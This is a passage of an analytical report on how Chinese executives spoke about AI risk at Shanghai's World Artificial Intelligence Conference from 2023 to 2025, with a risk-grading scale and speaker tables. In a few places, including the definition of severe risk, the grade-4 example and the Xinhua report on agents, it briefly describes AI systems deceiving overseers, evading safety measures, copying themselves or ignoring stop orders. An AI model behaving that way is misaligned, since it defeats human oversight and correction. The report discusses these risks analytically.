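# What Chinese executives said about AI risk at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2023–2025

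## What is the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and what counts as a remark about AI risk?

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is an annual event in Shanghai that Chinese ministries and the city government co-host. It combines a trade fair, about a hundred forums and, since 2024, an intergovernmental meeting on AI governance. Founders and chief executives of Chinese AI companies speak there on the same programme as ministers, university scientists and foreign guests. The event therefore offers a yearly sample of what those executives are willing to say in public about the dangers of AI.

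Between 2023 and 2025 the state raised the event's political rank and gave AI risk a larger place on its programme. That change suggests the permission explanation, the hypothesis that official hosting and official risk language let company heads say more about risk than they otherwise would. Official hosting could just as plausibly make them say less, because a speaker who shares a stage with the premier has good reason to stay close to prepared phrases. "Executive" here means a founder, chief executive, chairman or other top manager of a company. Professors and the heads of state laboratories are a separate group because they have different employers and less commercial interest in what they say.

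### From a letter in 2018 to the premier in 2024

Xi Jinping sent a letter to the first conference, in September 2018, instead of attending. Li Qiang, then Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and the city's most powerful official, read it aloud. *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2018) reports that Xi asked countries to work together on the new problems AI posed in law, security, employment, ethics and government. Vice Premier Liu He and company heads also spoke, including Jack Ma, then chairman of the e-commerce group Alibaba. *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world* (He, 2018) quotes Ma on how deeply smart technologies would reach into society. General talk of security and ethics therefore goes back to the event's first morning, so an executive who brought up ethics in 2024 needed no new permission.

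In the years that followed, the conference looked more like Shanghai's own event. Its best-known moment came in 2019, when Ma debated Elon Musk of Tesla. *World-Class Platform for AI Cooperation and Exchange* (Yuan, 2025) still listed the debate among the highlights. Li Qiang spoke at the 2021 opening as the city's Party secretary, according to the commission's report, *Global experts in the field of artificial intelligence gathered in Shanghai today* (2021). He attended in the same post a year later, while the head of the industry ministry sent a video, according to the commission's *Intelligent connectivity, infinite multiverse* (2022). In 2023 his successor, Chen Jining, and the mayor led the officials at the opening. The central government's speaker was Xu Xiaolan, a vice-minister of industry, whose remarks China Daily reported in *Event showcases nation's leading role, breakthroughs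 in artificial intelligence* (2023).

The conference changed significantly in 2024, when the organisers renamed it the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs joined the hosts, and Li Qiang returned, now as premier. He addressed about 1,000 people, according to the ministry's *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), on the day the conference issued its Shanghai Declaration on AI governance. He attended again in 2025, the year of the Global AI Governance Action Plan. In 2026 Xi Jinping opened the conference in person, as the ministry announced in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

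Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, reports on WAIC and also hosts a forum there. Its *Special Edition* (2025) interprets Premier Li Qiang's second visit as a sign of continued support from China's top leadership, and adds that no official of such rank had attended before 2024. That is correct about premiers, but the rank of central government officials at the opening had not risen steadily. A vice premier attended in 2018, and nobody of comparable rank did in 2023. Li's own history with the event may also partly explain his return. The Foreign Ministry's involvement, which began in 2024, is harder to attribute to his personal ties, and it makes that year the natural dividing line for any before-and-after comparison.

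The city government briefs the press before each conference. The hosts, sessions and exhibition figures below come from briefings by the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) and from two Information Office of Shanghai Municipality releases, both titled *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024, 2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum dates | 6–8 July | 4–6 July | 26–28 July |
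| Highest official at the opening | Chen Jining, Shanghai Party secretary | Li Qiang, premier | Li Qiang, premier |
| National bodies hosting with Shanghai | 7 | 8, with the foreign and education ministries as newcomers | 9, with the state-assets commission as newcomer |
| Top sessions | Opening and closing ceremonies; plenaries on technological innovation and on industrial development | Opening ceremony and plenary; main forums on global governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers | Opening ceremony and main forum; high-level governance meeting; plenaries on scientific frontiers and on development and safety |
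| Exhibition | 50,000 m², over 400 exhibitors | over 52,000 m², over 500 companies | over 70,000 m², over 800 companies |

### Who is in the room, and who decides what they say

WAIC has a large commercial side. For 2023 the city planned more than 100 procurement tours and over 20 meetings to match buyers with sellers, and for 2025 it promised that more than 200 start-ups would pitch to over 100 investment institutions. An executive at WAIC therefore speaks to customers and investors as well as to officials, some of whom regulate the speaker's company. The hosts include the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. If a company head says nothing about catastrophe, possible reasons include political caution and a reluctance to frighten buyers.

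The conference's sessions differ in rank. Concordia AI singles out the main forum, which it describes as an extension of the opening ceremony backed by several ministries, and the two plenaries on the first day. About a hundred smaller forums rank below these. Safety first had its own plenary in 2025, while Concordia AI counted 16 smaller forums on safety and governance that year, up from 15 in 2024. The growth in official attention to safety was therefore almost entirely in the top-ranked sessions.

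Rank probably affects tone as well. Samm Sacks, a China technology specialist at the think tank New America, attended in 2026. She wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on that year's conference, that officials and academics used "careful language on stage", while the smaller sessions went deeper into how to govern AI agents. A mild remark at the main forum and a sharp one at a smaller session are therefore poor evidence of a change over time, unless the comparison accounts for the setting.

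Many organisations seem to share the choice of speakers. At the planning meeting for 2023, the events company Donghao Lansheng, which helps run the conference, put out an open call for forum hosts and speakers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023). Tencent, the internet company, addressed the same meeting as a partner of the conference. In 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a government-supported group of institutions launched that February, organised the safety plenary. The Shanghai AI Lab, a district government and an academic alliance jointly organised the scientific plenary. Session hosts presumably invite most of their own speakers. It is less clear who chooses the speakers for the main forum, though an open call seems unlikely when a premier attends.

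Whether anyone reads the speeches beforehand is murkier still. No public WAIC rule appears to settle the point, and the evidence comes from neighbouring cases:

- From March to July 2023 eleven authorities ran a national clean-up of forums, company events included, to keep them to a "correct orientation", as China's Ministry of Culture and Tourism set out in *论坛活动专项清理整治工作方案* (2023), the work plan. The main targets were sham official events and forums that existed to collect fees. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities order crackdown on irregular forums* (2023) appeared the day after that year's WAIC closed.
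- The China Association for Science and Technology, one of WAIC's hosts, told its member bodies to apply for approval of international conferences at least a month ahead and to set topics that strengthen China's voice. The instruction is in the China Association for Science and Technology's *中国科协国际合作部关于进一步规范在华举办国际会议申报工作的通知* (2023).
- Universities go further. Under the Communication University of China's *中国传媒大学举办哲学社会科学报告会、研讨会、讲座、论坛管理办法*, the host of a talk in philosophy or social science must first learn the speaker's political leanings and the main points of the talk. Shandong Management University, in *关于进一步加强学校哲学社会科学报告会、研讨会、讲座、论坛管理的意见* (2018), traced its similar procedure to documents of the central Party and government offices.

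These rules show that checking speakers in advance is ordinary administrative practice in China, though none of them mentions WAIC and the university rules cover a different kind of event. Speakers are probably checked in some way at a conference that the premier opens, but we can only guess how closely anyone would read a chief executive's slides on chatbots.

### Words with more than one meaning

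Much of the difficulty in interpreting Chinese remarks about AI risk comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety (a machine does no accidental harm) and security (protection against attackers or threats to the state). In 2024 Li Qiang told the conference that China takes the *anquan* of AI seriously. The Foreign Ministry's English summary says he stressed "the security and governance of AI". *WAIC 2024* (2024), from UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, translates the same passage as "the governance of AI safety". The subject of the 2025 plenary was also translated both ways, as "development security" in the city's English release and as "Development and Safety" by Concordia AI. An English quotation in which an executive promises "AI safety" may therefore be a translation of a sentence about data leaks.

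"Controllable" (可控) is just as ambiguous. Li Qiang wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", a stock phrase in Chinese policy. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina collection, points out that "controllable" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It can also mean that people stay in control of AI.

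"Loss of control" (失控) is a narrower term, used here for situations in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A speaker who uses it is usually doing more than repeating the stock formula, but context matters because the term can also describe a market or a rumour.

Severe risk means the risk of mass harm, either because people misuse AI, for instance to make weapons, or because they lose control of it. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI used the term in a 2025 framework for managing "severe risks" from general-purpose models. These include cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves or carry out AI research unchecked. Job losses, biased algorithms and leaked data are serious but fall outside the term.

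Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Speakers differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. At WAIC, the phrase also serves as advertising. The 2023 fair, for example, included an exhibition called "Towards General Artificial Intelligence".

### A scale for sorting remarks

The vocabulary is so loose that two readers can easily disagree about whether an executive "warned about AI". The scale below is an unofficial reading aid made for this comparison, and its example sentences are invented.

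| Grade | What the speaker mentions | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No risk | "Our new model halves the paperwork in a bank branch." |
| 1 | General assurance | "We put safety first and keep our AI controllable." |
| 2 | Present harms | "Swindlers already clone voices with tools like ours." |
| 3 | Severe misuse | "A model this able could help a small group build a biological weapon." |
| 4 | Loss of control | "A system that rewrites itself may one day ignore our order to stop." |

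A remark's grade reflects the most serious danger the speaker presents as real. Ambiguous words get the lower reading, so "controllable" without further explanation and Li Qiang's 2024 formula both get a 1. A speaker who mentions runaway machines only to dismiss the idea has not given a warning, but the dismissal should be noted separately.

The grades are based on what people say, which may differ from what they believe or what their companies do. A higher grade doesn't mean greater harm, since an engineered epidemic (grade 3) could kill as many people as a rogue system (grade 4). Loss of control is the highest grade because it concerns the product itself. Company heads can blame criminals for misuse, but they would be responsible for a system that escaped their control, so they would probably be slowest to raise that risk.

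Forecasts of AGI need a separate entry. A prediction that AGI will arrive in five years may be a warning, but it may equally be a pitch to investors or a way to recruit engineers, so counting every bold forecast as concern would overstate executives' alarm. People can also fear the misuse of today's models without expecting AGI. The permission explanation applies only to warnings, because Chinese officials have promoted AI at WAIC since 2018 and executives have always been free to express optimism there.

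In his video address to the 2023 conference, Musk both predicted that robots might one day outnumber people and called for oversight in case a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans, should outsmart them. He is not a Chinese executive, but his speech is a useful example because two newspapers reported different parts of it. China Daily reported the call for oversight. *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023), a Shanghai Daily article reposted by the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, reported the prediction about robots but did not mention the danger.

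### Gaps in the record

Anyone who read only the Shanghai Daily article would have wrongly concluded that Musk said nothing about risk. Both newspapers are state media, so the omission does not look like the result of a general ban. The article was a round-up of products and industry news, and the reporter may have picked the livelier quotation. Most Chinese executives draw far less attention than Musk, so there may be no second article reporting what the first left out.

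Full transcripts are scarce. The government released only a summary of the premier's 2025 speech, and Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall, found that the speech covered some topics in more depth than the summary. Official accounts of the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's meetings with Chinese officials that year do not specify which dangers they discussed. Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享* (2018), an unofficial compilation of speeches from the first conference, covers only some of the guests. Press access was also restricted. To report from WAIC in 2025, Chinese journalists needed a state-issued press card and foreign journalists needed a resident's press card or a journalist visa, according to the World AI Conference's *2025世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议记者报名通道开启* (2025).

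A missing report is therefore weak evidence that an executive said nothing about AI risk. Grade 0 is justified only where a transcript or recording exists; elsewhere, the entry can only be "none reported". Concordia AI looks for remarks about safety and has good reason to publish a striking one, so an executive's absence from its account of a flagship session is stronger evidence of silence than an absence from a trade round-up. It did not, however, cover all the smaller forums.

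Editors may also have changed what they chose to print between 2023 and 2025. Once the premier had made governance a theme of the conference, a state newspaper had more reason to report a company head's worries, so the kind of warning that went unreported in 2023 could have been printed in 2025. Executives would then seem bolder in news reports even if they talked exactly as before, making the permission explanation look stronger than it is. Recordings are the best way to avoid this problem where they exist, as they do for all three hours of the 2025 safety plenary.

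## What did executives say about AI risk at the 2023 conference?

The Chinese executive Jack Ma was reassuring about AI in his 2019 debate with Elon Musk. They spoke for 45 minutes on 29 August, including time for prepared questions from Chinese internet users, according to *AI face-off* (Dai, 2019). In the edited transcript, Caixin Global's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019), Ma called it "impossible" for machines to control people, because human beings could never create anything smarter than themselves. Musk disagreed. When Ma added that street-smart people were never scared of AI, Musk replied that this sounded "like famous last words".

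Ma's part scores 0 on the risk scale and is marked as a dismissal, because he raised machine control only to rule it out. Musk's scores a 4, but the fit is loose. He was sure that machines would overtake people, but in the published exchanges he did not explain how people would lose control of them. The state broadcaster reported the disagreement openly. CGTN (2019) quoted Musk's prediction, "We will be surpassed in every single way, guaranteed", and itself called AI a "fascinating yet dangerous technology". So a foreign guest could predict at this conference that machines would surpass human intelligence, five years before a premier attended. Ma could probably have partly agreed with few consequences, but he seems simply to have thought that Musk was wrong.

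### Musk's video address

By July 2023 Chinese companies were racing to build rivals to ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released the previous November. *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai, spotlighting homegrown AIGC* (Li, 2023) reported that there were more than 80 large Chinese models by 3 July. Over 30 of them were on show at the conference.

Risk had a modest place on the official programme. At its June briefing, the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality announced forums on AI governance and the ethics of science, and promised new research on risk assessment and the ethics of large models. Officials were therefore already discussing AI risk the year before the premier's return, which matters for any comparison with 2024.

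Musk's video lasted eight minutes (Qu and Cao, 2023, *Elon Musk says he has faith in China's ability to develop AI*). He spent much of it on robots and self-driving cars, and urged care even with those. He treated AGI as a separate, more serious matter. DesignRush's *Elon Musk Renews Push for Tighter AI Regulations* quotes him defining AGI as a computer intelligence "smarter than all humans at everything" and saying, "That is something we should be concerned about."

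The fullest Chinese account of Musk's speech appeared the next morning in Wenhui Daily (2023), a Shanghai newspaper. Musk asked the audience to imagine tens of thousands or even millions of advanced computers with deep intelligence. He said such a "superintelligence" carried risk and that regulation had to keep it working in an orderly way. *WAIC 2023* (She, 2023) quotes a milder line from the same speech, about "some chance of a negative future".

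The speech gets a 4. Musk described machines that outdo everyone at everything and need rules to keep them in order, which is hard to read as anything but a worry about control. A strict reader could argue for a lower grade because he did not say outright that machines would stop obeying.

Musk was more careful about politics. Qu and Cao noted that he praised China's prospects in AI but did not mention the American export restrictions on advanced chips. He had business reasons to please his hosts, since Tesla's Shanghai factory made more than half of the company's cars, according to The Star's *Elon Musk lauds China's AI prowess while warning of tech's dangers*. Evidently he did not expect a warning about AGI to offend his hosts.

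### What the Chinese executives talked about

Shanghai expected more than 50 top Chinese and foreign executives. Only a small part of what they said was published, mostly in paraphrase. The table lists grades for the Chinese executives whose remarks appear in Wenhui Daily, the news site Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023) and a release from the AI company SenseTime (2023). Translations from Chinese are unofficial.

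| Executive | Reported subject | What decides the grade | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ken Hu, Huawei | Models for particular industries | Models should "go deep and get practical" | None reported |
| Dowson Tang, Tencent | Custom models for business customers | General models "easily go wrong" in a fifth of cases and cause confusion | 2 |
| Wang Haifeng, Baidu | Made-to-order industry models | Companies struggle with "cost and difficulty" | None reported |
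| Xu Li, SenseTime | Demand for large models | Wants to lower "cost and threshold" | None reported |
| Tang Xiao'ou, SenseTime | His team's research; fear of AI | On machines surpassing people: "I don't believe it" | None reported; dismissal |
| Yu Kai, Horizon Robotics | Ethics and governance, with Yann LeCun | No words of his own in the reports | None reported |
| He Xiaodong, JD.com | Digital doubles of real people | Five minutes of footage are enough for a copy | None reported |
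| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | Open research problems | Models forget a conversation once it ends | None reported |
| Yang Hua, CloudWalk | AI and women's employment | AI will "take away some jobs we know" | 2 |
| Chen Yunwen, DataGrand | AI and women's employment | AI can lighten people's workload | None reported |

Both grades of 2 are generous. Wenhui Daily printed two versions of Dowson Tang's point on the same day. In the direct quotation, Tang, who ran Tencent's cloud and business services, said that a general model could solve 70 to 80 per cent of problems in a hundred settings but might not fully meet a company's needs in any given one. That is a product limitation and would earn no grade. Only the reporter's paraphrase mentions errors and confusion. In either version, the remark was part of a sales pitch, since Tencent was offering to build each customer a smaller model that would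 make fewer mistakes.

Yang Hua, a director and deputy general manager of the computer-vision company CloudWalk, told a forum for women in AI that she expected dull, repetitive jobs to disappear and people to be freed for more creative work. She compared the alarm over AI to the panic that greets every new technology. Li Shuang, deputy general manager of Zhongzhi Economic and Technical Cooperation, a company outside the AI industry, made the session's bluntest forecast. Li said that AI would very probably replace any job whose decisions take less than five seconds.

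Ken Hu, Huawei's rotating chairman, spoke at the opening with the city's leaders present. He used an old Chinese maxim about reading ten thousand books and travelling ten thousand miles to explain that a model first learns from masses of data and then has to be useful in real industries. One of his examples was a model that forecasts a week of global weather in seconds. According to Li, he said Huawei's Pangu models supported more than 400 business uses in over ten industries. These reports include no remarks by him about safety.

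He Xiaodong, a vice-president of the online retailer JD.com, showed a video of himself introducing the company's research, then revealed that both his likeness and the presenter in the video were computer-generated. He said the system could copy a person's face, expressions, accent and tone of voice from five minutes of film. Swindlers can use the same technique to impersonate a relative or a boss. Mentioning that risk would easily have earned the talk a grade 2, but Wenhui Daily reported the demonstration only as an impressive product.

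SenseTime had two speakers at the conference. Xu Li, its chairman and chief executive, launched new models at the company's own forum on 7 July. The Chinese text of the release quotes him on explosive demand from industry and on making models cheaper to use. SenseTime was clearly already working on safety, because on 18 July, ten days after the conference closed, it announced SenseTrust, a toolbox for checking the ethics and security of models. The timing suggests that SenseTime treated safety as a separate product.

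Tang Xiao'ou counts as an executive here because he founded SenseTime, though Wenhui Daily introduced him by his other title, professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. He told the opening session that he liked to listen to *xiangsheng*, traditional Chinese comic dialogue, before going to sleep, and that he would ask himself how a machine could ever surpass such an interesting soul. It was a warm joke, but he was taking the same position Ma had taken in 2019. As far as the reports show, no other Chinese company head mentioned machines surpassing people that year.

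### Yu Kai's conversation with Yann LeCun

The longest reported discussion of how to keep powerful AI safe involved a Chinese founder, Yu Kai, but the coverage includes only the remarks of his guest, Yann LeCun. Yu, founder and chief executive of Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for self-driving cars, spoke by video link with LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. China Daily's *Future of AI takes centerstage at WAIC 2023* (2023) gives their subject as ethics and governance, while Yicai Global (2023) gives it as AGI and future standards.

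LeCun began by rejecting the term AGI. He argued that all intelligence, including human intelligence, is specialised, and that models trained only on text do not understand the physical world and cannot plan. He still proposed a way to control more capable systems. Engineers would build goals into an AI as guardrails, requiring it to be honest, submit to human aims and never deceive or dominate people. Breaking a rule would trigger something like fear or pain in the system. He suggested starting with an AI about as intelligent as a rat in a test environment and teaching it to behave well before raising its abilities step by step towards the human level.

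He flatly opposed strict regulation. According to Wenhui Daily's 8 July summary, he said that open source, which means publishing software so that anyone can use and change it, was the only way to make AI platforms safe and useful in the long run. He argued that people would one day deal with the whole digital world through AI assistants, and that a few companies should not control them. The assistants would also hold all human knowledge, so they needed to learn from many sources.

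This is a good argument against concentrated power, but it does little to address the dangers at grades 3 and 4. Anyone who can change a published model can also remove its guardrails, including the ones LeCun had just proposed. Yu may have raised this objection with LeCun. Huanqiu, China Daily and Wenhui Daily all reported LeCun's view of open source but not Yu's, so Yu's entry in the table contains very little about what he thought.

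### The companies without a speaker on record

There is evidence of products or memberships for several large AI companies, but not of a named executive talking about safety at the conference. Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, exhibited a testing platform that continuously asks generative models trick questions to find their weak points. Li compared it to a hacker who never sleeps. *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放* (Wang, 2023) describes how the speech-recognition company iFlytek let visitors quiz its Spark model. Alibaba, Baidu, JD.com and CloudWalk joined a group for developers of large models, according to Shine's *Experts call for ethically responsible AI solutions* (2023), which also reported calls for trustworthy AI. No remark about risk by an executive of MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, has been found.

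Ant's platform shows that engineers took faulty answers seriously enough to build a tool to counter them. It is not graded here because an exhibit is not a public statement by a company head.

Baidu's best-reported speaker was its technology chief, Wang Haifeng. Xinmin Weekly (2023) reported his figures for the newest version of the company's model, including a 50 per cent gain in performance. In the same article, *当AI沾染人类恶习之后*, Chen (2023) wrote that experts, scholars and people in the industry had called at the conference for "safe, reliable, controllable" AI. That call would score a 1 for any executive who joined in, but Chen attributed it to the whole group. The article's own examples of risk were invented facts and a chatbot that users had taught to insult minorities.

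Even sessions with risk in the title could be about other subjects. Wenhui Daily's report on a forum billed as covering the opportunities and risks of AGI dealt with the shortage of computing power and AI's electricity consumption, which might reach 5 per cent of the world's supply by 2030. The newspaper said experts at the scientific plenary debated AGI's effect on society, but the topics it reported were energy, chip design and film-making.

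### Did the strongest warning come from a foreigner?

In the available record, Musk's 4 is well above the doubtful 2 from two Chinese executives. Thin coverage of less famous speakers could explain some of that gap. But Wenhui Daily gave the conference at least four pages over two days and printed Musk's superintelligence passage, so its editors had no rule against the subject. They would probably have noticed a similar warning from Ken Hu, though it is harder to know whether they would have printed it as readily from the head of a Chinese company.

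Nationality explains less than the gap suggests, because the other executives from foreign companies sounded much like the Chinese ones. Hou Yang, who ran Microsoft's business in China, listed six principles for responsible AI, including fairness, safety and privacy, which scores a 1. David Holz, founder of the image generator Midjourney, did not expect strong AI soon and warned that people who think too much may miss many opportunities. Only Musk described a severe danger, and he had already done so on the same stage in 2019, so his remarks are weak evidence of how foreign executives in general saw the risk.

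What the speakers were selling probably mattered more. Hu, Dowson Tang, Wang and Xu were all trying to persuade customers to buy large models. Musk was promoting robots and cars, and he told the audience that Tesla was not concentrating on AGI. The contrast is imperfect, because he announced his own model company, xAI, less than a week later.

The evidence fits badly with a general ban on the subject. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, had already warned about AI in May. *AliCloud, Baidu, and 360 Bosses 'See Eye to Eye'* (Lv and Liu, 2023) reports that the heads of Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and the security company 360 discussed safe and controllable AI at another forum in China in late June. On 2 July, four days before WAIC opened, 360's founder Zhou Hongyi told an audience in Beijing that large models should be "kept in a cage" at first, according to *Chinese tech entrepreneur says large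 language models should be 'kept in a cage'* (Shen, 2023). Chinese company heads could evidently raise the subject that summer before a premier did. That counts against the strong form of the permission explanation, in which they stayed quiet in 2023 because nobody had yet allowed them to speak. A weaker form remains possible, in which a premier's words make the subject feel safer, or more expected, on the Shanghai stage in particular.

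## What did executives say in 2024, when the state issued the Shanghai Declaration?

The 2024 conference was the first test of the weaker form of the claim, that a premier's attention makes company heads more willing to talk about danger. Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening ceremony on 4 July, where Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, presented the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. If the claim is right, what company heads said over the three days of the conference should reflect that willingness.

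### The premier's speech

Li Qiang talked mainly about cooperation and growth. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he wanted countries to do research together, let data and equipment cross borders, and help developing nations catch up. He also proposed cheap AI services for small businesses and the public. He turned to governance last, calling for common rules and an international mechanism open to every country.

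The ministry's summary mentions risk twice. It repeats the stock formula about keeping AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", and it lists law, security, employment and ethics as fields in which AI raises new challenges. Xi Jinping had named the same four in his 2018 letter, which the premier cited. Executives therefore heard almost nothing about risk beyond what officials had said at the first conference.

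On the published record, Premier Li Qiang sounded milder in front of China's AI industry in Shanghai than he had in front of foreign investors and politicians in Davos. In January 2024 he told the World Economic Forum that human control over AI was a red line, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). The official summary of his Shanghai speech does not contain that phrase, though it may have left something out.

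### What the Declaration covers

The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) is short and general. The English text opens with praise for AI's potential and a mention of "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics", followed by five parts.

| Part | Main promises | Wording on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI development | Joint research, shared data sets, AI in factories, logistics and mines, equal rights for all countries | Effects on employment |
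| 2. AI safety | Data protection, testing by level of risk, ethical review | Leaked data, hacking, disinformation, use by terrorists and criminals |
| 3. Governance system | A global mechanism with the United Nations as the main channel, more say for developing countries | Accountability, in general terms |
| 4. Public participation | Consultations, surveys, education | Public awareness of AI safety |
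| 5. Quality of life | AI for health care, schools, care of the elderly and sustainable development | None |

The safety part begins with data security and privacy, which may reflect the drafters' priorities. It then discusses technology that people can review, monitor and trace. The passage on misuse covers malware, the manipulation of public opinion and fabricated news. It also includes a promise to stop "terrorists, extremist forces, and transnational organized criminal groups" from using AI for illegal activities.

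That last promise is the closest the Declaration comes to addressing severe risk. It does not mention weapons or mass casualties, and a terrorist's illegal use of AI could mean anything from writing propaganda to planning an epidemic. Ambiguous wording gets the lower score on the risk scale, so the Declaration scores a 2, though one could easily argue for a 3.

The Shanghai Declaration does not mention loss of control. It uses the word "controllability" twice and calls for the use of AI tools against AI risks to be based on "human decision-making and supervision", but neither phrase describes a system that people can no longer stop.

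The Shanghai Declaration placed few demands on companies. It encouraged "self-discipline norms for the industry" and listed enterprises among the many bodies that should play their "due roles" in governance. It also promised stronger accountability, without specifying who would be accountable to whom.

Chinese developers already had much stricter duties under domestic rules. Since 2023 they have had to register public chatbots and image generators, and give regulators access before release. By the end of 2024 they had registered 302 systems, according to Concordia AI. The required assessment checks for politically unacceptable content, discrimination and commercial violations. So in July 2024, the head of a Chinese company quite likely associated "AI safety" with testing what a chatbot may say.

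### Who issued it, and what standing it has

Accounts of who issued the Declaration differ. The Foreign Ministry wrote that "the conference" did. Jin and Qian (2024), in *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub*, credited the city. Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) presented it as a statement of China's position. The text uses "we agree" and "we decide", but the published version has no list of signatories to identify "we".

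The Declaration also sets no deadlines and creates no body to check compliance. At the opening, Chen Jining said only that he looked forward to "positive responses" from governments, scientists and industry, according to China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024). The Declaration is best understood as a statement of Chinese policy that others may choose to support.

Much of that policy was already public. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024) that the Declaration was meant to extend and carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched in October 2023. Cai also found China's position largely consistent with the Bletchley Declaration, which China, the United States and 26 other countries endorsed at a British summit in November 2023. The two declarations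 do share a wish for cooperation, but the Chinese government had endorsed a stronger warning at the British summit, eight months earlier, than the Shanghai drafters gave. The Bletchley signatories warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and the Shanghai drafters did not.

Stronger official statements also followed soon after the Declaration. In mid-July the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that on 9 September a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that listed biological weapons among the possible misuses of AI and raised the possibility that AI might become uncontrollable. An executive who followed the official line at WAIC 2024 could have reached grade 2 or perhaps 3, but the Declaration contained no example of a grade 4 statement.

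### Where the company heads spoke

The 2024 programme had three main forums, on global governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers. This division put most company heads in different sessions from the ones about risk.

Chinese executives are also missing from reports of the opening plenary. Xinmin Evening News (2024), a Shanghai paper, gave the session a page and quoted university scientists, the head of the Shanghai AI Lab and Stephen Schwarzman, chairman of the American investment firm Blackstone. Zhang (2024) lists Sassine Ghazi, head of the American chip-design software firm Synopsys, among the day's speakers. Neither account includes a serving head of a Chinese company. A year earlier, Ken Hu of Huawei and Tang Xiao'ou of SenseTime had both spoken at the opening. When the premier came in 2024, Chinese executives seem to have no longer spoken alongside the officials, or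 at least the coverage left them out.

Robin Li (Li Yanhong), founder and chief executive of the search company Baidu, spoke at the industrial forum on the evening of 4 July, according to Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong* (2024). The heads of Ant Group, Zhipu AI and Huawei Cloud probably spoke there too, because Wenhui Daily reported them as part of the same debate, though it identified the session only for Li's remarks.

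Speakers at the forum disagreed openly about whether to publish their models and whether computing should happen on phones or in data centres, and Li criticised the whole industry. Although people expect talk of customers and costs at an industrial forum, an executive could presumably have mentioned danger without seeming out of place.

Executives who wanted a more suitable setting for discussing AI risk had many forums to choose from. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety and governance out of 107 in 2024, compared with 10 out of 133 in 2023, an increase from 7.5 to 14 per cent of the programme.

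### Robin Li's complaint about too many models

Li's speech was the most widely reported of any by a Chinese executive. He argued that developers should compete on applications instead of models, because a model without applications is worthless. He said competition among more than a hundred Chinese models had helped the country catch up but had wasted an enormous amount of resources, above all computing power. According to Chen (2024), in *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting*, he described the past year as "shocking announcements today, epic updates tomorrow".

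He backed this up with examples from Baidu's customers. Delivery companies were using its model to process orders in 19 seconds instead of more than three minutes. The model also handled over 90 per cent of their after-sales problems. At Baidu itself AI was writing about 30 per cent of new code. Daily requests to the company's models had grown from 200 million to 500 million in two months. (Liu (2024), in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*, turned those requests into 500 million daily users, which would be a far bigger claim.)

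None of this counts as a remark about AI risk, so the entry for Li is "none reported". Wasted computing power is an economic loss, and Li had an obvious interest in pointing it out, because Baidu already had a well-established model and would gain if some rivals gave up.

Two passages in the speech came close to the subject. In the first, Li argued against open models. He said a developer who takes one gets only a set of parameters and still has to do further training and "security alignment", which means making the model refuse harmful or forbidden requests. He presented this as extra work and did not raise the obvious safety objection to Yann LeCun's defence of open source the year before. Li's reported case against open models was about price, speed and performance.

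In the other passage, Li predicted the spread of agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. He thought they were the most promising use of AI and expected millions of them in medicine, education, finance and manufacturing. According to Concordia AI, the state news agency Xinhua published an article on 17 July, less than two weeks after the conference, about the danger that such agents might deceive people, evade safety measures and escape human control. If Xinhua could write about the subject then, it can hardly have been forbidden on 4 July. Li was selling agents, which is enough to explain why he didn't discuss their dangers.

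### Models that make mistakes

Several executives admitted that their products did not work well enough. Caixin's *China's AI Models Struggle to Bring Transformative Use, Executive Says* (2024) presents these admissions as industry "concerns". The details come from an AI-generated summary that Caixin published with the article, so the exact wording is uncertain.

Xu Li of SenseTime said in a speech on the opening day that existing Chinese models worked mainly as a memory for data and struggled to support specialised uses in fields such as banking and health care. He was describing a commercial problem, not a risk of harm. The next day, SenseTime launched a new model that it compared with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's best. The Shanghai municipal government's *Chinese developers vaunt their intelligence at technology exhibition* (2024) describes how Xu Li used test scores to promote the company's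 models, and a "zero cost" offer to developers who switched from OpenAI. OpenAI was about to restrict access from mainland China.

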